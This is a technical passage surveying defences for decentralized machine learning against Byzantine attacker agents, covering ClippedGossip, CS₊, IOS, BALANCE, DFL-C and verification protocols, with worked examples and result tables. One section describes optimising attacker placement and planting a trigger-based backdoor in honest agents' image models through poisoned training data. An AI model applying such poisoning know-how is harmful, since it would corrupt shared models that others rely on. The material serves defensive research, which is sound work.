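Suppose 1,000 honest agents each have four honest neighbours and average their own model with every model they receive, weighting all of them equally. A single attacker linked to all 1,000 supplies a sixth of every average, although it is only one agent in 1,001. Suppose instead that 200 attackers are linked to the same honest agent and to nobody else. They make up a sixth of the population and supply almost all of that agent's average, but they can influence the other 999 honest agents only through it.

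He and colleagues write δᵢ for the attackers' share of honest agent i's average, and they measure the attackers' influence by the largest such share, δmax. This measure is also flawed, because the 200 attackers produce a much larger δmax than the single attacker but do less harm to the network as a whole. They believe that an average of the δᵢ could replace the maximum.

The agents can choose weights that an attacker can't increase by adding links. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, two neighbours with dᵢ and dⱼ links give each other a weight of 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)). The attacker with 1,000 links should then get a weight of only 1/1,001. It can claim to have fewer links, but an agent with five neighbours will never give it more than 1/6.

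### Clipping each neighbour's pull

In He and colleagues' method, ClippedGossip, agent i measures how far each neighbour's model is from its own, and shortens any difference longer than a clipping radius τᵢ:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ(t) + Clip(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t), τᵢ)),

where Clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖). Whatever attacker k sends, it can move agent i by at most Wᵢₖτᵢ in one round.

In the earlier example, the honest agents A, B and C had values 0, 1 and 2, and the attacker kept them from moving by sending them −3, 1 and 5 respectively. With a radius of 1, A counts B's and C's values as +1 each and the attacker's as −1, so it moves to 0.25. C moves to 1.75 in the same way, and B stays at 1.

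The radius has to shrink as the honest agents come closer together, though. If it stays fixed, the attacker can keep pushing A and C apart by the full radius while their honest neighbours' pull weakens, and the gap between A and C stops shrinking at 2/3.

The radius in He and colleagues' proof does this, but an agent can calculate it only if it knows which neighbours are honest. In their experiments, agents instead set the radius from the distances to their closest neighbours, and the proof doesn't cover this version.

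The guarantee depends on the *spectral gap* γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the honest agents averaged only among themselves, their distance from the average would shrink by at least a fraction γ per round. Let V be their mean squared distance from the average before a round of ClippedGossip. Afterwards, their mean squared distance from that same average is at most

(1 − γ + c√δmax)² V,

and the honest average itself has moved by at most c√(δmax V), where c is a constant. The first bound promises progress only if δmax is below γ²/c².

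This condition is hard to meet. One of the test networks was a torus with a spectral gap of 0.131. Even if c were 1, δmax would have to be below 1.7%, but a single attacker next to an agent with four honest neighbours can have a weight of 1/6. ClippedGossip still did better there than the other defences that He and colleagues tested, so the guarantee is of little use for predicting where the method fails.

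### One attacker between two groups

On some networks, no method works. He et al. consider two large groups of honest agents, A and B, each fully connected. A single link joins the groups, and a single attacker has one link to each group. Every agent in A holds the value 0. A has two links to the outside, and its members can't tell which one leads to the attacker.

- In the first case, everyone in B also holds 0, and the attacker pretends to be a group just like B in which everyone holds 1. The honest average is 0.
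- In the second case, everyone in B holds 1, and the attacker pretends to be a group in which everyone holds 0. The honest average is 0.5.

A sees one group of 0s and one group of 1s in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Making the groups larger doesn't reduce the error, even with 1,000 agents in each, when the attacker holds only two of about a million links.

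The attacker doesn't need to equivocate here. It can follow the protocol exactly as an honest group would and lie only about what is behind its links. The bottleneck causes the damage by giving one agent as much influence as a thousand.

### Summing differences robustly

Gaucher and colleagues put ClippedGossip and several other defences into one framework, which they call robust gossip. Agent i updates its model by

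xᵢ⁺ = xᵢ + η F(differences xⱼ − xᵢ, with their weights),

where η is a step size. If F simply adds up the weighted differences, this is ordinary gossip. A defended version replaces the sum with a rule that limits the attackers' effect.

Let b be the largest total weight of attackers next to any honest agent. With weights of 1, b is just the largest number of Byzantine neighbours. If zⱼ is the difference from neighbour j, a rule F is a *(b, ρ)-robust summation* if

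‖F − Σ wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρ b Σ wⱼ‖zⱼ‖²,

where both sums run over the honest neighbours only. The left side is the squared error that the attackers cause, and a smaller ρ means a better rule. If all of an agent's honest neighbours hold the same model as the agent itself, the right side is zero and the attackers can't move it at all. Under plain averaging, by contrast, an attacker can drag agents away after they have agreed.

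*Geometric trimming* discards the longest differences, up to a total weight of b, and sums the rest. An attacker can choose messages whose differences are just short enough to be kept, so that the agent discards honest ones instead. The agent then loses an honest difference and adds a false one that can be equally large. This doubles the error, and because ρ measures the squared error, ρ is 4.

*CS₊*, the rule that Gaucher and colleagues propose, clips long differences instead of discarding them. With weights of 1, its clipping radius is the length of the 2b-th longest difference. At most b of the 2b longest can come from attackers, so at least b honest differences are as long as the radius or longer. So the attackers' combined pull is no greater than that of honest neighbours with the same total weight. CS₊ also shortens some honest differences, but it preserves their direction. Its ρ is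 2.

The agents A, B and C show how much this matters. Let all weights be 1, with b = 1 and η = 1/3. The attacker sends −1 to A, 10 to B and 3 to C:

- With trimming, A sees differences of +1, +2 and −1. It discards the +2, which came from C, and the other two cancel. C discards A's value in the same way. B discards the attacker's 10, and its two honest neighbours cancel. Nobody moves, so the attacker can freeze the agents for ever.
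- With CS₊, A clips everything to the second-longest difference, which is 1. It adds +1, +1 and −1 and moves to 1/3. B moves to 4/3 and C to 5/3, so the gap between A and C shrinks from 2 to 4/3.

No other message to A could have stopped it from moving up by at least 1/3 in this round.

### The limit for any method

How many attackers a rule can tolerate depends on the honest agents' *algebraic connectivity*, μ₂. This is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of their Laplacian, the one that belongs to the Fiedler vector. If μ₂ is greater than 2ρb and η is small enough, the honest agents' mean squared distance from their initial average shrinks in one round to at most

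1 − η(μ₂ − 2ρb)

times its previous value. CS₊ therefore has a guarantee if 4b is below μ₂, and geometric trimming if 8b is below μ₂.

Gaucher and colleagues also prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind unless 2b is below μ₂. Suppose three groups each have m agents, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to k agents in each of the others. One group is Byzantine. Everyone in the first honest group holds x, and everyone in the second holds y. The attackers tell the first group that they hold x and the second that they hold y.

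The first group can't rule out that the agents claiming y are the attackers. In that case, all the honest agents already hold x, and any movement would introduce error. The first group must therefore stay at x, and by the same reasoning the second group must stay at y.

Here b = k and μ₂ = 2k, so the network is exactly at the limit. The proof works only because the attackers tell the two groups different things, as C did in the triangle of A, B and C. If they had to broadcast one value, at least one group would not hear its own value repeated.

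Agreement depends on how well the honest groups are connected to each other, not on how many honest neighbours each agent has. With m = 1,000 and k = 8, each honest agent has 1,007 honest neighbours and only 8 Byzantine ones, yet the two groups never agree. However, the limit applies to guarantees that use only μ₂ and b, so a particular network may tolerate more attackers than the limit.

### How many attackers among 21 agents?

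In a fully connected network with weights of 1, μ₂ is the number of honest agents and b is the number of attackers. The condition 2b < μ₂ then requires more than twice as many honest agents as attackers, so attackers must make up less than a third of all agents. Exact consensus over private links has the same bound.

With 21 agents and f attackers, μ₂ is 21 − f:

| Rule | ρ | Condition | Attackers tolerated |
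|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1 | 2f < 21 − f | 6 |
| CS₊ | 2 | 4f < 21 − f | 4 |
| Geometric trimming | 4 | 8f < 21 − f | 2 |

Gaucher and colleagues reach ρ = 1 only with a version of clipping that requires knowing which agents are honest. It is an open question whether a practical rule can also reach ρ = 1. ClippedGossip belongs in the bottom row because its ρ is 4 even when its clipping radius is set using this knowledge.

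These figures apply when every message arrives on time. If agents proceed without waiting for the slowest messages, up to a total weight of b, the proven ρ doubles and the number of attackers CS₊ is guaranteed to tolerate drops from 4 to 2.

Sparse networks tolerate far fewer attackers. Six honest agents all linked to one another have a μ₂ of 6, so the limit allows each of them two Byzantine neighbours. If the same six form two triangles joined by a single link, μ₂ is about 0.44, which is too low for even one Byzantine neighbour.

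None of these conditions depends on the number of model parameters, whereas staying inside the convex hull of the honest models would require more agents than parameters. Robust gossip avoids this requirement because it is only guaranteed to bring the honest models closer to their average in squared distance.

### What remains after many rounds

On a sparse network, one round of gossip removes only part of the disagreement, so agents may need many. But the attackers can shift the honest average a little in every round. For 21 fully connected agents with two attackers, Gaucher and colleagues' bounds for CS₊ work out as follows, in units of the honest agents' initial standard deviation:

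| Rounds | Remaining disagreement, at most | Total shift of the honest average, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.64 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.85 |

The attackers' influence fades as the honest agents converge, so the total shift stays finite, but it can be larger than the agents' initial disagreement. These are worst-case bounds, and real attackers may achieve much less. Agents that need only rough agreement can stop early and avoid some of the shift.

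When agents are learning, their gradient steps keep creating new disagreement, which gives attackers new room to lie. How much depends on data heterogeneity. Let ζ² be the mean squared distance between the honest agents' individual gradients and their average gradient. He and colleagues prove that training with ClippedGossip brings the squared gradient of the average loss down to about

δmax ζ²/γ²,

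but not necessarily to zero. More training doesn't remove this error, because an attacker can imitate an honest agent with unusual data. If all honest agents have the same data distribution, ζ is zero and the error disappears.

The bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/γ², so better connections reduce it a lot. He et al. added one random link between two groups joined by a single link, which raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. If nothing else changed, this would cut the bound by about 70%.

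Agents can also gossip several times between gradient steps. In Gaucher and colleagues' analysis, let γ now stand for μ₂ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the honest Laplacian, and let δ be 2ρb/μ₂. The remaining error is of the order of ζ²/(γ²(1 − δ)²) with one round of gossip per gradient step, and δζ²/(γ(1 − δ)) with about 1/(γ(1 − δ)) rounds. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, and ignoring constants, the extra rounds reduce the error from 400ζ² to 10ζ² but require about 20 times as many messages.

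### How the defences performed

Some defences fail even without attackers. In an experiment by He and colleagues, one group of agents had the digits 0 to 4 and the other had the digits 5 to 9, again with a single link between the groups. Three earlier defences, including trimming each coordinate, reached only about 50% accuracy because each group discarded the one model that came from the other group, so it never learned the other five digits. ClippedGossip did as well as plain averaging because it limits an unusual model's influence without removing it.

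Even with the same data, the two groups settled on different solutions, so averaging models across both groups lowered accuracy. For two of the earlier defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, averaging the models within one group gave over 80% accuracy, while averaging the models of both groups gave less than 30%.

Gaucher and colleagues compared CS₊, geometric trimming, ClippedGossip and a filtering rule called IOS under four attacks (Dissensus, Spectral Heterogeneity, A Little Is Enough and Fall of Empires). They trained a network of two groups of 13 agents to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network's μ₂ is 16, which limits any method to 7 Byzantine neighbours per agent. CS₊ is guaranteed to tolerate 3, and trimming 1. They tested between 1 and 11 Byzantine neighbours per agent.

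Only the CS₊ defence still performed well under Spectral Heterogeneity. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that the defences broke down in the order their theory predicts, and that trimming failed well before the limit.

They also trained on CIFAR-10 with two groups of eight honest agents and a μ₂ of 12. The captions give one Byzantine neighbour per agent, but the table of settings gives three. This matters because CS₊ has a guarantee on that network for one or two Byzantine neighbours, but not for three. In a third set of tests, they linked 20 honest agents at random to vary μ₂ while keeping the number of attackers fixed.

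The evidence is better for a simpler task in which agents only averaged vectors, because Gaucher and colleagues ran it with six random seeds instead of one.

### Choosing which models to keep

In *nearest-neighbour averaging*, from Farhadkhani and colleagues, each agent discards the f models furthest from its own and averages the rest. On a fully connected network with equal weights, this is the same as geometric trimming, so the attacker that froze A, B and C would freeze them here too.

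*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) proposes IOS, short for "iterative outlier scissor". An agent calculates the weighted average of its own model and those it received, then discards the received model furthest from that average. It recalculates the average and repeats the process until the number of discarded models equals its estimate of how many of its neighbours are Byzantine.

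The two rules can discard different values. Suppose an agent holds 10 and receives 0, 1, 2 and 9, with equal weights and one suspected attacker. Nearest-neighbour averaging discards the 0, which is furthest from 10, and the agent moves to 5.5. IOS discards the 9, the received value furthest from the average of 4.4, and the agent moves to 3.25. An attacker that sends each agent something close to that agent's own model will therefore avoid being discarded more easily under nearest-neighbour averaging. But if the 9 came from the only other honest agent with similar data, IOS has discarded a model it should have kept.

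Wu and colleagues designed IOS to avoid giving some agents more influence than others, a problem that can arise without any attackers. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 form a line, and their individual losses are lowest at 0, 7 and 0. Each agent averages equally over itself and its neighbours, so agents 1 and 3 each give agent 2 a weight of 1/2, and agent 2 gives itself 1/3. Over many rounds, agent 2 counts for 3/7 of the result instead of 1/3. The agents end up around 3, although their average loss is lowest at 7/3.

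To avoid this, the weights that all agents together give to any one agent must also add up to 1. Metropolis–Hastings weights have this property, but many robust rules lose it on sparse networks. Wu and colleagues compared eight rules, and only IOS and ClippedGossip preserve it. They prefer IOS because the number of Byzantine neighbours is easier to estimate than a good clipping radius.

In one of their tests, with ten honest agents and two attackers on a random network, IOS had the highest accuracy, while the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum did poorly. But IOS has a weak guarantee. According to Gaucher and colleagues, it holds only if 8b√h ≤ μ₂, where h is the number of honest agents. On a fully connected network, the guarantee requires at least 64 honest agents to tolerate one attacker.

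In a third method, BALANCE, each agent also compares its neighbours' models with its own, but it keeps every model within a certain distance instead of discarding a fixed number. The table includes CS₊ for comparison.

| Method | Compares each model with | Treatment of distant models |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | The agent's own model | Discards the f furthest |
| IOS | The average of the models not yet discarded | Discards the furthest, one at a time |
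| BALANCE | The agent's own model | Discards all beyond a threshold |
| CS₊ | The agent's own model | Keeps them but shortens their pull |

According to *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, the tests of BALANCE mainly used networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours, but also included fully connected, ring, random and small-world networks. The attackers' positions were fixed in advance, without regard to where they would do the most damage.

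### Drawing new neighbours every round

If all agents can reach one another, they don't need fixed neighbours. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025), each honest agent requests models from s randomly chosen agents in every round and combines them with its own using a robust aggregation rule.

Agents request models instead of sending them out, so an attacker reaches only the agents that happen to choose it. If agents chose their own recipients, an attacker could send a false model to everybody in every round. An attacker can still send a different model to each agent that chooses it, and El Mrini and colleagues allow for this.

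The main risk is that an honest agent draws too many attackers in one round. With 100 agents, 10 of them attackers, and each agent drawing s = 15 others per round, a draw includes about 1.5 attackers on average. But the 90 honest agents make 18,000 draws over 200 rounds, and El Mrini and colleagues calculate that the worst of these should include no more than 7 attackers. Counting the agent's own model, this gives an *effective adversarial fraction* of 7/16, or 44%. This fraction has to stay below half, or an agent may face a majority of attackers.

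The number of requests each agent needs to make grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. In a simulation of 100,000 agents with 10% attackers, El Mrini and colleagues found that 30 requests per agent were enough to keep an honest majority in every draw for 200 rounds. This is a little optimistic, because a binomial estimate gives about a 6% chance that some honest agent will draw 16 or more attackers at least once in that time. But with 30 requests each, agents send only 3 million models per round, instead of about 10 billion if every agent requested a model from every other.

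In tests with 20 agents learning CIFAR-10, 3 of them attackers, accuracy was close to 75% under three attacks when each agent requested models from six others. Requesting models from all 19 others did not improve accuracy. The convergence proof doesn't cover this result because it requires κ + 1/h to be below 1/6, where κ measures the error of the aggregation rule and h is the smallest number of honest models in any draw. Here h is only 4, so 1/h alone is 1/4, which is too large.

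El Mrini and colleagues also compared their method with defences on fixed random networks with the same number of links. Random requests were more robust, especially with few links, and the worst-performing agent did better. In a fixed network, an agent can be surrounded by attackers for the whole of training, whereas random requests give it new neighbours each round. The method doesn't suit sensors that can reach only nearby devices, because it assumes that any agent can contact any other equally easily.

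### Where attackers do the most damage

On a fixed network, attackers may be able to choose which agents to compromise. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement* (2026) gives each possible set of attackers a score, based on how much weight flows from them to honest agents:

Φ = average over honest agents i of Σₜ Σₖ (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ,

where k runs over the attackers and t over the rounds from 1 to T. The entry (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ is the weight with which agent k's value reaches agent i after exactly t rounds. With T = 1, the score is the average of He and colleagues' δᵢ. Later rounds add the influence that reaches agents indirectly, through honest ones.

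Choosing the agents with the most links often gives a low score, because two of them may influence the same part of the network. The attacker can instead add one agent at a time, choosing the one that raises the score most, and then try swapping agents to raise it further.

In the tests, 50 agents with five attackers trained on MNIST for 30 rounds, using plain averaging. In the first attack, the attackers added the same large error to their models in every round. In the second, they put a small white square on some of their training images and labelled them all as 0, to teach the honest agents' models a *backdoor* that would make them read any image with the square as a 0. The table shows the accuracy lost to the first attack, in percentage points, and the share of marked images that the honest agents misread under the second.

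| Network | Accuracy loss: random / most links / best score | Backdoor success: random / most links / best score |
|---|---|---|
| A few heavily linked hubs | 14.1 / 19.6 / 20.5 | 20% / 50% / 60% |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 13.1 / 19.3 / 20.8 | 17% / 50% / 61% |
| Links only between nearby agents | 15.2 / 15.3 / 20.6 | 32% / 29% / 49% |
| Linked groups of five | 19.8 / 19.9 / 20.8 | 41% / 39% / 45% |

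The attackers' placement made a large difference when some agents were much better connected than others, but little difference when all positions were similar. Each attacker sent the same model to all its neighbours, so these effects did not depend on equivocation. The chosen placements remained effective even when the honest agents used robust aggregation. A defence tested only against randomly placed attackers may therefore look stronger than it is.

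### When plain averaging does better

An attacker that only puts false labels on its training data, and otherwise follows the protocol, is much weaker than the attackers these defences are designed for. It can't send an arbitrary model, and it sends the same model to every neighbour. Against such an attacker, a plain weighted average can do better than a robust rule.

Suppose four honest agents hold 0, 0, 0 and 8, so their average is 2. A fifth agent trains on false labels and ends up at 3. If all the agents are linked and all weights are equal, plain averaging brings them to 2.2, an error of 0.2. With nearest-neighbour averaging and f = 1, the three agents at 0 discard the honest agent's 8, keep the fifth agent's 3, and move to 0.75.

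If the attacker could send 1,000 instead, plain averaging would move every agent to about 202. The three agents at 0 would discard the 1,000 and get exactly 2.

Plain averaging has an error equal to the attackers' share of the weight times the distance between their average model and the honest average. A robust rule adds error whenever it discards or scales down an honest model, and this error grows as the agents' data differ more. Plain averaging is therefore better when the honest agents' data differ widely and the false labels don't push the attackers' models much further from the honest average than the honest models are.

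A small error in the average model can still hide a targeted attack. The backdoor attackers also changed only their training data. With plain averaging, five of them made the other 45 agents misread up to about 60% of the marked images.

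## What is gained when every agent aggregates the same updates?

Attackers can keep honest agents' models different because each agent averages a different set of values. Agents can prevent this by agreeing on one list of updates and then applying the same deterministic rule to it. Agents that start the round with the same model then end it with the same model.

In the earlier example, honest agents A, B and C held 0, 1 and 2, and an attacker froze them by sending −3, 1 and 5. If the agents first agree on a list of values, all three record the same number z for the attacker. Suppose they then drop the highest and lowest of the four numbers and average the other two. All three move to the same value, so the attacker can't keep them apart. That value lies between 0.5 and 1.5 whatever z is, so the attacker can still bias it by up to 0.5 from the honest average of 1.

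The rule still has to be robust, because with a plain average of the agreed list, the attacker could move all three agents to any number.

*Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) describes this design for fully connected networks. The agents use an interactive consistency protocol to agree on the list. The paper's lower bounds for learning with a trusted server still apply, because their proofs don't depend on attackers sending different vectors to different agents.

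### Agreeing on a common subset

DFL-C, the system from Li and colleagues, applies the design to agents that keep their data private and have no deadlines for messages. Each round has four steps:

1. Every agent trains the shared model on its own data, which gives it an update to propose.
2. It sends the update to everyone by reliable broadcast, so honest agents deliver the same version or none at all.
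3. The agents run a binary agreement protocol, a series of yes-or-no votes, to settle which updates to use.
4. Each agent computes a trust score for every update on the list and adds the weighted updates to the shared model.

The third step is necessary because reliable broadcast doesn't make updates arrive everywhere at the same time, so one agent may have eight updates when another has seven. After the vote, every honest agent uses the same list of at least N − F updates, where N is the number of agents and F is the maximum number that may be Byzantine.

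DFL-C needs N to be at least 3F + 1. Suppose N = 3F + 1. A version of an update needs echoes from N − F = 2F + 1 agents before an honest agent will support its delivery. Any two groups of that size share at least F + 1 agents, because their sizes add up to 4F + 2 and there are only 3F + 1 agents in total. At most F of the shared agents are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. As in Bracha's protocol, two versions therefore can't both get enough echoes.

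With ten agents and at most three attackers (F = 3), any two groups of seven share at least four agents, so at least one shared agent is honest. With nine agents and three attackers, two groups of six might share only the three attackers, who could echo both versions.

The same numbers ensure that most updates on the list are honest, since at most F of its 2F + 1 or more updates are false. With ten agents, at most three of seven are false. This holds wherever the attackers are in the network. If agents used only their neighbours' updates, three attackers could surround one victim.

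An equivocating agent's broadcast can complete, although Li and colleagues claim in their proof sketch that it never does. One of the versions may get enough echoes for everyone to deliver it, as in the earlier example of Bracha's protocol. The models still match, because every honest agent then uses that version.

### Trust scores

An update gets a high score for the round if it is close to its N − F − 2 nearest neighbours among the other updates, and if the same agent's updates have changed little over recent rounds. In the tests, both factors count equally. The agent's trust score S then moves a fifth of the way towards its share of the round's scores:

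S(t) = 0.8 S(t − 1) + 0.2 q/Σq,

where q is the agent's score for the round and the sum runs over all the updates on the list. An agent whose update misses the list loses 20% of its trust, so after three misses it has about half left. This is lenient because the cause may only be a slow connection.

An agent that equivocates loses all trust and is excluded. Li and colleagues describe this exclusion as permanent, but their formula counts only accusations from the last H rounds.

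These penalties introduce a new way for models to differ. The scores are weights in the aggregation, so all honest agents must compute identical scores. If some of them have seen proof that an agent equivocated and others haven't, they will give its later updates different weights. Li and colleagues' consistency argument covers the list of updates, but it doesn't explain how agents record the same accusations. The agents could use the same process to agree on accusations as on updates.

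### How DFL-C performed

Li and colleagues tested networks of 4 to 13 agents, in which up to a third of the agents, rounded up, were Byzantine. Because of the rounding, this can be one more than the proofs allow (for example, four out of ten instead of three).

The most informative comparison is with a version that keeps the consensus protocol but replaces the trust scores with ordinary averaging. When attackers sent different updates to different agents, both versions came close to the accuracy of a central server with no attackers. When attackers trained on false labels, the version without trust scores did clearly worse, and it was also more vulnerable to a backdoor at the start of training. Consensus was therefore enough to handle conflicting updates, but agents still needed protection from harmful updates that everyone received.

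They also compared DFL-C with BALANCE, in which each agent accepts only neighbours' models that are close to its own. The table shows accuracy with ten agents when the Byzantine agents trained on false labels. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small images of clothing.

| Images | Agents' data | DFL-C | BALANCE, average | BALANCE, worst to best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Similar | 88.6% | 82% | 75–87% |
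| Fashion-MNIST | Fairly different | 79.2% | 71% | 57–81% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Very different | 68.3% | 55% | 35–69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 55.9% | 51% | 43–56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fairly different | 51.2% | 45% | 32–54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 45.7% | 36% | 19–48% |

The best BALANCE agents did about as well as DFL-C, but the worst did far worse. This gap matters if, for example, several drones have to classify the same target and act on the answer.

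Little of this gap can be due to equivocation, since the attackers only used false labels. Each BALANCE agent also received updates from just five neighbours, whereas DFL-C agents combined at least N − F updates from the whole network. Even without attackers, DFL-C was about 3 to 6 percentage points ahead on Fashion-MNIST. Testing BALANCE with every agent receiving updates from all the others would separate the benefit of a common list from the benefit of more data.

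### Do the agents have to agree exactly?

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, argue that exact consensus is too expensive for models with billions of parameters, and that learning doesn't require it. They replace it with a weaker task called *averaging agreement*. Each honest agent starts with a vector. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two honest vectors. The agents choose a number N (here a measure of precision, not the number of agents) and must end with vectors that satisfy two conditions:

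- The largest distance between two honest vectors is at most Δ/2ᴺ.
- The honest average has moved by at most CΔ, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on N.

The first condition limits disagreement and the second limits bias. Both apply to deterministic methods, while randomized methods have similar limits on expected squared distances. The vectors don't have to stay in the convex hull of the honest agents' starting vectors, so the number of agents needed doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

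El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this task is equivalent to collaborative learning. An algorithm for either one can be converted into an algorithm for the other with essentially the same C.

The agents start with identical models and run averaging agreement twice in each training step. They first run it on their gradients, with increasing precision over training, and each agent updates its model with the result. They then run it on the models, which halves the largest distance between them. Let K be the largest difference between two honest agents' true gradients at the same point. Training brings the gradient of the average loss down to a length of about CK, up to a tolerance that the agents choose.

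Conversely, a learning algorithm can be used to solve averaging agreement. Suppose agent j holds the vector xⱼ and uses the loss ‖θ − xⱼ‖², whose gradient is 2(θ − xⱼ). Two agents' gradients then differ by at most 2Δ, so K = 2Δ. The gradient of the average loss is 2(θ − x̄), where x̄ is the honest average. If the learning algorithm reduces the length of this gradient to at most about CK, the agents' average model is within about CΔ of x̄, as averaging agreement requires.

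Because of this equivalence, any limit on averaging agreement is also a limit on learning. Without deadlines, neither is possible with 3f or fewer agents, and no algorithm can achieve a C below 2f/h, where h is the number of honest agents.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two algorithms for networks without deadlines. In *minimum-diameter averaging*, an agent waits for q vectors, where q is at most h, and averages the q − f that are closest together. This method tolerates attackers that send different vectors to different agents, but it requires more honest agents. The second algorithm uses reliable broadcast, so each attacker can get only one vector accepted. An additional exchange ensures that any two honest agents have at least n − f vectors in common, and each agent then trims every coordinate.

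They measured how much slower ten agents trained with algorithms set to tolerate one attacker than with plain averaging, in which every agent sent its update to all the others. The values of C in the table come from their formulas, and the best possible value is 0.22.

| | Minimum-diameter averaging | Reliable broadcast and trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Agents needed | 6f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Attackers tolerated among ten agents | 1 | 3 |
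| C with ten agents and f = 1 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| Slowdown, large models, similar data | 1.5–1.7 times | 22–24 times |
| Slowdown, large models, different data | 3.9–4.8 times | 46–51 times |
| Slowdown, small models, similar data | 10–12 times | 188–226 times |
| Slowdown, small models, different data | 38–41 times | 317–442 times |

Training is faster when agents have similar data because they can skip agreeing on gradients. The slowdown relative to the baseline is greater for small models, which are so quick to send that the extra rounds of messages take up most of the time.

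Preventing equivocation raised the number of attackers tolerated from one to three, but it made training of large models about 10 to 16 times slower than minimum-diameter averaging. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had not optimized their code, so a better implementation could narrow this gap. Minimum-diameter averaging can also require a lot of computation, because the number of possible subsets grows very quickly. With 31 agents and five attackers, each agent has to choose among 65,780 subsets every time it averages.

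El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that the two methods need only 4f + 1 and 2f + 1 agents in networks with deadlines. The 2f + 1 figure must depend on signatures or something similar. Otherwise the argument using the ring of six machines would rule it out, since averaging agreement also requires agents that start with the same value to keep it.

### Dividing the work and checking it

When agents train on public data, they can check one another's work directly. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol for volunteers who pool their computers to train a large model. The protocol assumes that fewer than half of the volunteers are Byzantine and that everyone has access to all the training data.

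With ten agents, each one splits its gradient into ten parts, keeps one, and sends a different one to each of the others. Agent 1 combines everyone's first part, agent 2 everyone's second part, and so on. Each agent then sends its combined part to all the others. For 4 GB gradients, each agent uploads 7.2 GB in total, compared with 36 GB if it sent its whole gradient to every other agent.

An agent combines its part using CenteredClip, which finds the point where the pulls of all the inputs cancel. Each input pulls the point toward itself by the distance between them, up to a maximum of τ. For the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 5 with τ = 1, the answer is 1.5, because 0 and 5 pull by 1 in opposite directions, and 1 and 2 do the same by 0.5.

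In this arrangement, an attacker can best equivocate when it returns its combined part, because it could send each agent a different version. The protocol therefore requires agents to broadcast hashes of their gradient parts and their combined part before sending them, and recipients check what they receive against the hashes. If an agent broadcasts two conflicting hashes, the others ban it.

All agents could also receive the same incorrect combined part. Checking it fully would require all the inputs, so the agents instead jointly draw a random direction after the hashes are public, and each reports how strongly its own input pulls the combined part in that direction. If the combined part is correct, these numbers add up to zero.

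To catch false gradients, the agents draw one or more validators at random after each step, and each validator recomputes another agent's gradient from the public data. If a validator reports an error, everyone repeats the calculation and bans whichever of the two agents was wrong. An agent that never receives data it was due can't prove this to the others, so the protocol lets it remove the other agent by leaving too. Each such removal takes out at least one attacker and at most one honest agent. If one of each leaves, seven attackers out of 16 agents would become six out of 14, a slightly smaller share.

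In one test, 16 agents trained on CIFAR-10, and seven of them began attacking after 1,000 steps. The others usually banned all seven within another 150 steps. With the stronger of two clipping settings, one validator per step was enough to recover from every attack except A Little Is Enough, which required two. Two validators use an eighth of the computing power. Without attackers, final accuracy was 0.6% lower than with plain averaging.

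All the attacks in this test used false gradients, so the test didn't show how well the hash checks handle conflicting messages. The protocol also isn't suitable for hospitals or phones, because a validator can't recompute a gradient from data it isn't allowed to see.

### Agreeing without seeing the updates

Most of these methods reveal each agent's update to the others, which may be able to reconstruct that agent's training data. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) lets agents find the median of every coordinate without revealing anyone's values. Each agent answers whether its value is at most p, and the method counts the yes answers. If more than half the agents say yes, the next p is lower, and otherwise it is higher. Ten questions narrow the range containing the median by a factor of about 1,000.

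Each agent splits its answers into secret shares and sends them to a small committee. The committee verifies that each answer is a 0 or a 1 without learning which, so an attacker can change a count by at most one. Committees pass their totals up a tree to a root committee, which adds random noise for privacy and announces the count. If an attacker sends inconsistent shares to different committee members, the honest members can detect or correct them.

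The method assumes message deadlines, certified public keys, fewer than a quarter Byzantine agents, and attackers that choose whom to corrupt before the protocol starts. Touat and colleagues estimate that computing the median of a single number, with 10% attackers, requires the busiest agent to send and receive 392 GB in a network of 1,000 agents and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. This traffic grows slowly with the number of agents, but even at 1,000 agents it is far too high for training. If it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the busiest of 1,000 agents would handle about 35 million GB per round for a model with 90,000 parameters.

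Privacy also limits the choice of aggregation rule, because some complicated rules would be too slow under encryption. One of them, CAF, reached 97% accuracy on MNIST under the Fall of Empires attack in tests without encryption, while the median's accuracy fell to 18%. These tests had 25 attackers among 100 agents, and the agents' data differed greatly.

### Checking only at the end

When attacks are rare, agents may prefer not to defend against them in every round. In Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues' *VALID* (2024), agents train by plain averaging with their neighbours and check everything afterwards. If no attacker is present, they get the same result as ordinary training and avoid the accuracy loss that robust rules can cause. If an attacker is present, each honest agent either ends up with an acceptable model or raises an alarm.

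The checks cover the record of every model and gradient sent during training. To pass, an agent must have sent the same values to all its neighbours, and each of its models must follow from its previous model, its gradient and the models it received. The agents compare short hashes instead of the full records. The hashes are linear (the hash of a sum is the sum of the hashes), so agents can check the averaging formula on the hashes alone. Each agent reveals its secret hashing key only after everyone has committed to a first set of hashes, which stops attackers from preparing false records that would pass.

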